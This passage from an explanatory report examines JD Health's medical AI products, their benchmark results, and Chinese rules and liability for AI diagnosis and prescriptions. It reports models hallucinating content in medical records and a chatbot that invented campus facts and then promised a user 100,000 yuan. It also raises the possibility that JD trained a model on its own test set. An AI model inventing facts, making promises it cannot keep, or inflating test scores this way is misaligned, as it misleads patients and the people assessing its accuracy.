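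The stress tests in version 5.0 are more useful for judging an AI doctor, because patients often leave things out and remember them later, and JMED doesn't test for that. Ding and colleagues took 90 cases and altered them by withholding facts, adding a contradiction or supplying test results late. On the cases with images, GPT-5.5 caught every contradiction in the unaltered version but only 29% when some facts were missing and others came late. In the same condition, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached a firm conclusion too early in 53% of cases, up from none. The exact percentages are unreliable, because there were only 15 image cases and another model judged the answers.

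### The digestive-cancer test set

On 19 September 2026, JD Health and Shen Lin's team at Peking University Cancer Hospital released a test set for the drug treatment of digestive tract cancers. The questions come from real treatment decisions, and the marking follows guidelines and expert consensus. This should test a specialist tool much better than a general exam would, and Shen's team is well qualified to write it.

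The company announcement, which 中金在线 reposted as *发布国内首个消化道肿瘤内科专病大模型评测集* (2026), gives neither the number of questions nor any model's score. It also describes the specialist model inside MedWork as trained with the test set. That may be loose wording for a model that JD improved after seeing its results. If JD did train the model on the test questions, a high score would mainly show that the model had memorized them, and the hospital would need new questions to measure its accuracy.

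### Known errors

*Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside study of a JD model's mistakes. Researchers in Shanghai, some of them from the laboratory behind MedBench, analysed answers that ten leading models gave between June and December 2024. One model was called Citrus-2.0, which is odd because JD didn't publish Citrus 1.0 until February 2025. The results pool all ten models, so they don't show how often JD's model went wrong.

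Of 11,909 errors in written answers, 39.7% were omissions, 17.1% were faults in causal reasoning and 16.1% were hallucinations, meaning invented content. In complex medical reasoning, 858 of 891 errors were omissions. The researchers call this a 96.3% omission rate, but it is the percentage of errors that were omissions, not the percentage of answers that left something out.

Omissions are hard to catch because everything on the screen may be true. In one example, a model listed the symptoms of intestinal tuberculosis but left out anaemia. A patient wouldn't notice, and a doctor in a hurry might not either. But when models wrote medical text such as consultation summaries, 64% of the errors were hallucinations. This is a risk for tools that draft medical records, because an invented allergy or illness could affect treatment for years.

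The models also did worse on safety and ethics than on medical knowledge, with 80% accuracy against 86%. Shuffling the answer options often changed their answers to the safety questions. These models are all about two years old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But in 2026 Zhou and colleagues at JD found a related problem when they tested a range of models on the MedRealMM consultations and compared them with the doctors who had treated the patients. The best models matched or beat the doctors on the criteria that reward good replies, but did worse than the doctors on those that penalise bad ones. The team concluded that patient safety was still an obstacle to using such models in real consultations.

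None of these tests followed patients who had used Dawei or the other AI Jingyi products. A proper study would have doctors independently assess the same patients, then check some weeks later which of them had turned out to be seriously ill and what Dawei had told them. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contained no dangerous mistakes, JD could say with 95% confidence that the true rate of such mistakes was below about one in 1,000. Its internet hospital handles that many consultations in under ten minutes, so following up the patients would be the hard part.

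## What Chinese rules require, and who is liable for a mistake

China regulates online medicine mainly through doctors and the institutions they work for. The rules strictly limit what doctors may do online and are fairly clear about who is liable for their mistakes. They are much less detailed about software such as Dawei, which advises patients with no doctor present.

### Online doctors may treat only returning patients

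China's basic rules, the 2018 互联网诊疗管理办法（试行） (national measures on internet diagnosis and treatment), limit online treatment to family-doctor services and follow-up visits for some common and chronic diseases. A physical hospital must already have diagnosed the patient, and the online doctor may treat only the condition diagnosed there. The doctor must sign any prescription electronically, and a pharmacist must check it before delivery.

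The 2022 Rules introduced restrictions on AI software, which under article 13 may not impersonate doctors or replace them in providing treatment. Article 21 requires the treating doctor to write the prescription personally, bans AI from generating prescriptions automatically, and forbids supplying medicine before a prescription exists. A doctor who finds that a case is a first visit must stop the online consultation and direct the patient to a physical hospital. The institution must keep medical records for at least 15 years, and chats and recordings for at least three years.

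*解读《互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）》*, by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun (顾, 李 and 尤, 2022), compares the final rules with the 2021 draft. The draft required doctors to receive patients in person, while the final version requires them to provide the treatment themselves. The lawyers read the new wording as covering every stage of care, including diagnosis. They add that software had been generating prescriptions and that some sellers had added the prescription after the sale. On their reading, doctors may still use AI as a reference.

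JD's diagnosis assistant fits that reading, since it drafts the record and a doctor answers. It is less clear whether doctors who approve a drafted prescription within seconds have written it "personally". The Rules set no minimum for how much of the thinking the doctor must do.

Beijing's draft rules added less to national requirements than headlines suggested. The 41-article draft, published by the city's health commission in August 2023, would ban AI-generated prescriptions, require three years of clinical experience and set periods for keeping records (Liang Shuang, 2023, China Daily). National rules already contained all three provisions, with the same record-keeping periods. The pharmacist's check described in *Beijing to Toughen Rules on Online Diagnosis and Treatment, Ban AI-Generated Prescriptions* (Zhang, 2023) was also in the 2018 measures. The draft did specify that order picking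 at the pharmacy should be traceable, which would matter to a company that runs both the online consultations and the pharmacy.

Hunan's February 2025 notice repeated the ban, but it came from the public health insurance authority. Designated institutions must connect to a provincial prescription platform, and e-prescriptions must come from doctors certified under the province's insurance system, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *Hunan Bars Use of AI to Prescribe Medicines* (2025). These requirements are probably easier to enforce than a general prohibition because an insurer can trace the prescriptions it pays for. Wei Zining, the director of a research institute on AI hospitals, said doctors could still use AI to read images and form treatment plans, as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China's Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions*.

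The 2022 Rules also address the conflict of interest in selling medicine, but only for people. Medical staff may not have their income tied to drug sales or steer patients to a particular seller for personal gain. An AI doctor has no income, and if JD set sales targets for the team behind Dawei, this rule probably would not cover them unless they counted as medical staff. 西直门外汉 argues that regulators should therefore examine the algorithm, the knowledge base and the performance targets.

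### Where information ends and diagnosis begins

Dawei's legality depends heavily on JD's distinction, reported by 杨, between reference advice and diagnosis. The 2018 and 2022 texts mostly don't apply to Dawei if it only provides health information, but article 13 reserves diagnosis and treatment for doctors.

Neither text draws the line precisely. The older implementing rules for China's regulations on medical institutions define diagnosis and treatment as using examinations, drugs, devices or surgery to judge a disease and relieve or cure it. A page explaining what causes fever clearly falls outside this definition. An answer that interprets one child's test result and names a medicine comes much closer to meeting it, because it uses an examination to assess a particular patient.

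JD could reply that Dawei doesn't examine anyone or prescribe anything, and that it leaves the choice to the user. A practical argument also supports JD's position. *AI热潮下医患问诊之变与辨* (2026), a Guangming Daily article, opens with a Beijing couple whose child woke with a fever. An AI app, which the article's summary doesn't name, gave them graded advice to watch the child at home, and the fever was gone by morning. If the law treated all advice about an individual as diagnosis, families would lose this kind of help and emergency departments would see more children who didn't need emergency care.

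But a label in the app can't settle the question alone. A court or regulator would presumably consider what the software did in the conversation. It might also consider how JD describes its products elsewhere, including its mention of "diagnostic tools" in its interim results.

The doctor digital twins are harder to reconcile with the rules than Dawei. Each imitates a named doctor, and article 13 forbids software from impersonating a doctor when providing treatment. Their main users are also chronic and follow-up patients, whom only registered doctors may treat online under the 2018 measures. *医生有了AI分身，看病会不一样吗* (吴佳佳, 2026), in Economic Daily, reports that JD's rival Ant Group offers similar twins and says they provide only health education. One sleep specialist's twin served 3.68 million people in a year, while the doctor handles at most 10,000 patient visits a year in person. No doctor could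 personally check that many conversations, so whether the twins are legal depends almost entirely on whether they provide treatment.

The rules on qualifications, first visits, records and prescriptions all apply when a JD doctor joins the conversation, but they mostly do not apply when Dawei answers alone and JD classes the answer as information, even though the patient has less protection then.

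### The rules applied to the feverish child

The table goes through JD's showcase and separates what the 2018 and 2022 texts settle from what depends on interpretation.

| Step | What the text settles | What is open to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Dawei asks about symptoms | AI may not replace a doctor in providing treatment | Whether these questions are part of treatment |
| Dawei suggests a test | An online doctor could not treat a first visit | Whether suggesting a test for sale counts as treatment |
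| A worker takes the sample | Neither text sets the sampler's qualifications | Other rules would decide this |
| Dawei interprets the result | A doctor's diagnosis must be the doctor's own | Whether Dawei explained the result or diagnosed the child |
| Dawei suggests medicine | AI may not generate a prescription | Whether naming a non-prescription medicine is treatment |
| The mother buys it | A prescription medicine needs a doctor's prescription first | Little, once the medicine is known |

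A new fever is almost certainly a first visit, so a doctor at JD's internet hospital could not take over and treat the child. Under the 2022 Rules, that doctor would have to stop and send the family to a physical hospital. JD could still use a doctor to decide how quickly the child should go.

The 2018 measures also require anyone prescribing online for a child under six to confirm that a guardian and a doctor in the relevant specialty are both with the child. A mother alone at home with a four-year-old wouldn't meet this condition, so she could hardly have obtained an antiviral for the child lawfully online. For an ordinary fever remedy, the only real dispute is over Dawei's advice.

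### Public AI services, health data and medical devices

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public, so Dawei falls within them. They require providers to take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable, and to state publicly the service's intended users and uses. They don't set a medical standard of accuracy. A tool that only hospital staff use, such as parts of Joy Doc, may fall outside them.

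Health information is sensitive personal information under China's Personal Information Protection Law, which generally requires separate consent and a specific, necessary purpose for processing it. These requirements bear on Dawei's long-term memory and any use of patients' conversations to train or test models. *厘清AI诊疗的法治边界* (法治网舆情中心, 2026), a digest from Legal Daily's website, reports calls for platforms to tell users clearly when their data is used to improve a model, and to let them withdraw and delete it. The law does not cover properly anonymised data. JD's researchers describe the consultations behind JMED as anonymised, but data meets the legal test only if nobody can identify the patient or reverse the process, so removing names from a long account of a rare illness might not be enough.

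Whether software counts as a medical device depends on the data it uses and its purpose. A Beijing draft inspection guide, *北京市人工智能医疗器械生产质量管理规范检查指南（征求意见稿）*, defines an AI medical device as one that uses AI on "medical device data" for a medical purpose. Such data include scans and heart traces. The national drug regulator's 2021 classification guidance excludes software that uses only patients' complaints or the written conclusions of test reports. A text-based version of Dawei could therefore fall outside device law even if it gives quite specific advice.

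JD's other products are more likely to need registration as medical devices. Software that marks suspicious spots during an endoscopy analyses device data for diagnosis, and would almost certainly need registration before hospitals used it clinically. 西直门外汉 also lists a JD tool that recognises allergies from images. Under national review guidance, a skin photograph from an ordinary camera can count as device data when the purpose is diagnosis, so even a phone app can qualify as a medical device. Registration applies to a particular product and intended use, so a certificate for one JD tool would not cover Jingyi Qianxun as a whole. Hospitals should look up the exact product and version in the regulator's public database before relying on it.

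China has a national standard for AI medical devices, GB/T 47941.1-2026. 中财网's *AI医疗迈入合规量产时代* (2026), a short item on a finance site, calls it the first of its kind in the country. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which companies need not follow unless a law or contract makes it binding. This standard is only the first part of a series. In October 2026 the drug regulator's inspection centre asked for comments on draft inspection points for AI devices, according to 中国食品药品网's notice. Both the standard and the draft concern devices, so they have little bearing on Dawei if Dawei isn't one.

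### The 2025 opinions and the drafts of 2026

The government wants more medical AI. In 2025, the National Health Commission and four other departments issued opinions on promoting and regulating it (*Gazette of the National Health Commission of the People's Republic of China*, 2025). The opinions set a goal of giving nearly every primary-care provider AI assistance in diagnosis and treatment by 2030 (董小红, *AI医疗迅猛发展 如何优化就医格局*, Xinhua, 2026). In June 2026, the commission encouraged community clinics to explore using AI to assist diagnosis and check prescriptions before approval (GMT8 Press, *National Health Commission*, 2026). This doesn't contradict the 2022 ban, because checking a doctor's prescription is different from generating one.

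The clearest rule on human review is still a draft. In June 2026 TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity, consulted on a guide that would require doctors to review and confirm AI diagnoses and treatment plans. Patients would be told how far AI was involved and could refuse it, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). The Wenzhou nutrition service already has doctor review. If the guide applied to Dawei, doctors would have to review the AI's advice before it reached many users. But it is a practice guide, not a statute, and JD could again argue that Dawei provides information.

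The Fujian Health Commission's copy of the national plan for random inspections, *2026年国家医疗随机监督抽查计划*, covers how internet hospitals manage online treatment, which gives inspectors a reason to look at companies like JD. An inspector could compare prescriptions with the conversations that preceded them, since institutions must keep both. It is less certain that the inspector could demand Dawei's own conversations if no treatment took place.

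### When a doctor signs after bad AI advice

Suppose JD's assistant drafts a record for a returning patient with bronchitis and leaves out a penicillin allergy the patient mentioned. The doctor signs the record and prescribes amoxicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. This falls under the Civil Code's rules on medical-damage liability, which require the medical institution to pay compensation if it or its staff were at fault and the fault caused the harm.

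The doctor can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software, because the allergy was in the conversation and the prescription was the doctor's. If software had written the prescription in breach of the 2022 Rules, the patient's case would probably be even stronger, because the Code presumes fault when an institution breaks rules on diagnosis and treatment. An internet hospital with its own licence is itself responsible, but if it is only the second name of a physical hospital, the physical hospital is responsible.

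The law is vague about how the loss should then be shared. 吴佳佳 notes that no detailed legal rules divide responsibility among the doctor, the institution and the technology provider when AI advice is wrong. The 2022 Rules largely leave partners to settle this by contract. This may matter little to a patient of JD's own internet hospital, since one group runs the hospital and supplies the AI. It matters more to the doctor, whose employer set the pace of work and chose the tool. A reply target of about 20 seconds could help show that the institution was also at fault.

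### When a hospital's tool is defective

Suppose Joy Doc misreads a kidney result at a partner hospital and drafts a high-protein diet that harms the patient. If a dietitian carelessly confirmed the plan, the hospital may be liable, as before. The patient may also have a product defect claim, which doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was careless. For a defective medical device, the Code lets patients claim from either the manufacturer or the hospital, and a hospital that pays can recover the money from the manufacturer if the defect caused the harm.

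This route works best if the tool is legally a medical device. If it isn't, lawyers may first have to argue over whether software running on a remote server is a product. The patient must then show a defect, and a single wrong answer from a language model doesn't necessarily prove one. 法治网舆情中心 cites a proposal in the newspaper 学习时报 to set clear rules on who must prove what when an algorithm causes harm. That would help, because JD can inspect the model and the patient can't. JoyAI-MedCode's traceable steps could be good evidence if JD kept them and had to hand them over.

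### When a user acts on Dawei's advice alone

If no doctor was involved, a claim for medical damage is difficult because it requires diagnosis or treatment by a medical institution. The user could argue that Dawei was treating patients on behalf of JD's internet hospital. Otherwise, the user would probably claim ordinary negligence, but the closest decided case is not encouraging.

The case was about university admissions. In June 2025, a man asked a general AI app about a university, and the app invented facts about one of the university's campuses. When he objected, it said it would pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and later suggested that he sue. He sued for 9,999 yuan in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The court held that an AI is not a legal person and can't make a binding promise for itself or for the company (浙江法治报, 2026).

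The court also treated the output as a service and not a product, so the user had to show fault and harm, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. The court found it sufficient that the company had used common industry methods to improve accuracy and had warned users about errors, as CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains. Neither side appealed, and Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG says the judgment is final.

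JD could rely on this ruling, but a medical case would differ in ways that should favour the user. Wrong advice about a fever can kill, so reasonable care ought to require more than it does for a question about a campus. JD also presents Dawei as an AI doctor, which invites more trust than a general chatbot does. Other Chinese courts aren't formally bound by the decision. Providers have also lost cases, including one in February 2024 in which the Guangzhou Internet Court held a provider liable for copyright infringement, according to Linklaters' *China*.

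A disclaimer would give JD only limited protection. A prominent warning that Dawei may be wrong and can't replace a doctor is evidence of care, as it was in Hangzhou. But under the Civil Code a contract term can't exclude liability for personal injury, so JD's user agreement couldn't remove a valid claim of that kind. A general warning is also a weak defense if Dawei specifically advised the user to stay at home.

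Causation may be the hardest thing for a user to prove. 俞, 沈 and colleagues (2026), in *3岁男童咳嗽咳喘 妈妈根据AI判断拒做检查 两天后拖成重症肺炎……*, describe a three-year-old in Hangzhou with a history of asthma. His mother typed his symptoms into an AI app, which the article doesn't name, and it identified an asthma attack. A paediatrician heard signs of pneumonia and advised a chest X-ray, but the mother refused and took home two days of inhaled medicine. The boy came back with severe pneumonia. If she sued, the company would probably have a strong argument that she had rejected a doctor's advice. Her case would be much stronger if she had relied on the app and never seen the doctor, but she would still have to prove that earlier treatment would have changed the outcome.

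法治网舆情中心 cites several critics who find the present law too general. Existing liability rules assume that a doctor leads and AI assists, so liability becomes less clear when the AI's own judgement becomes the decision. 学习时报 wants the law to define AI's role as an assistant and specify how doctors must check its output. This makes sense because a doctor can examine the patient and lose a licence, and an institution can pay compensation, while an AI can do none of these. A defined duty to check would also protect careful doctors, who can't be sure how much checking is enough.

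The proposal would help the patient with bronchitis most and the mother using Dawei least, because no doctor is involved in her case. To cover her, lawmakers would have to define which kinds of individual advice count as diagnosis, or make the operator liable for harmful advice whether or not it counts as diagnosis. The first option would probably require a doctor to review Dawei's riskier answers. The second would let JD decide whether such reviews cost less than paying claims.
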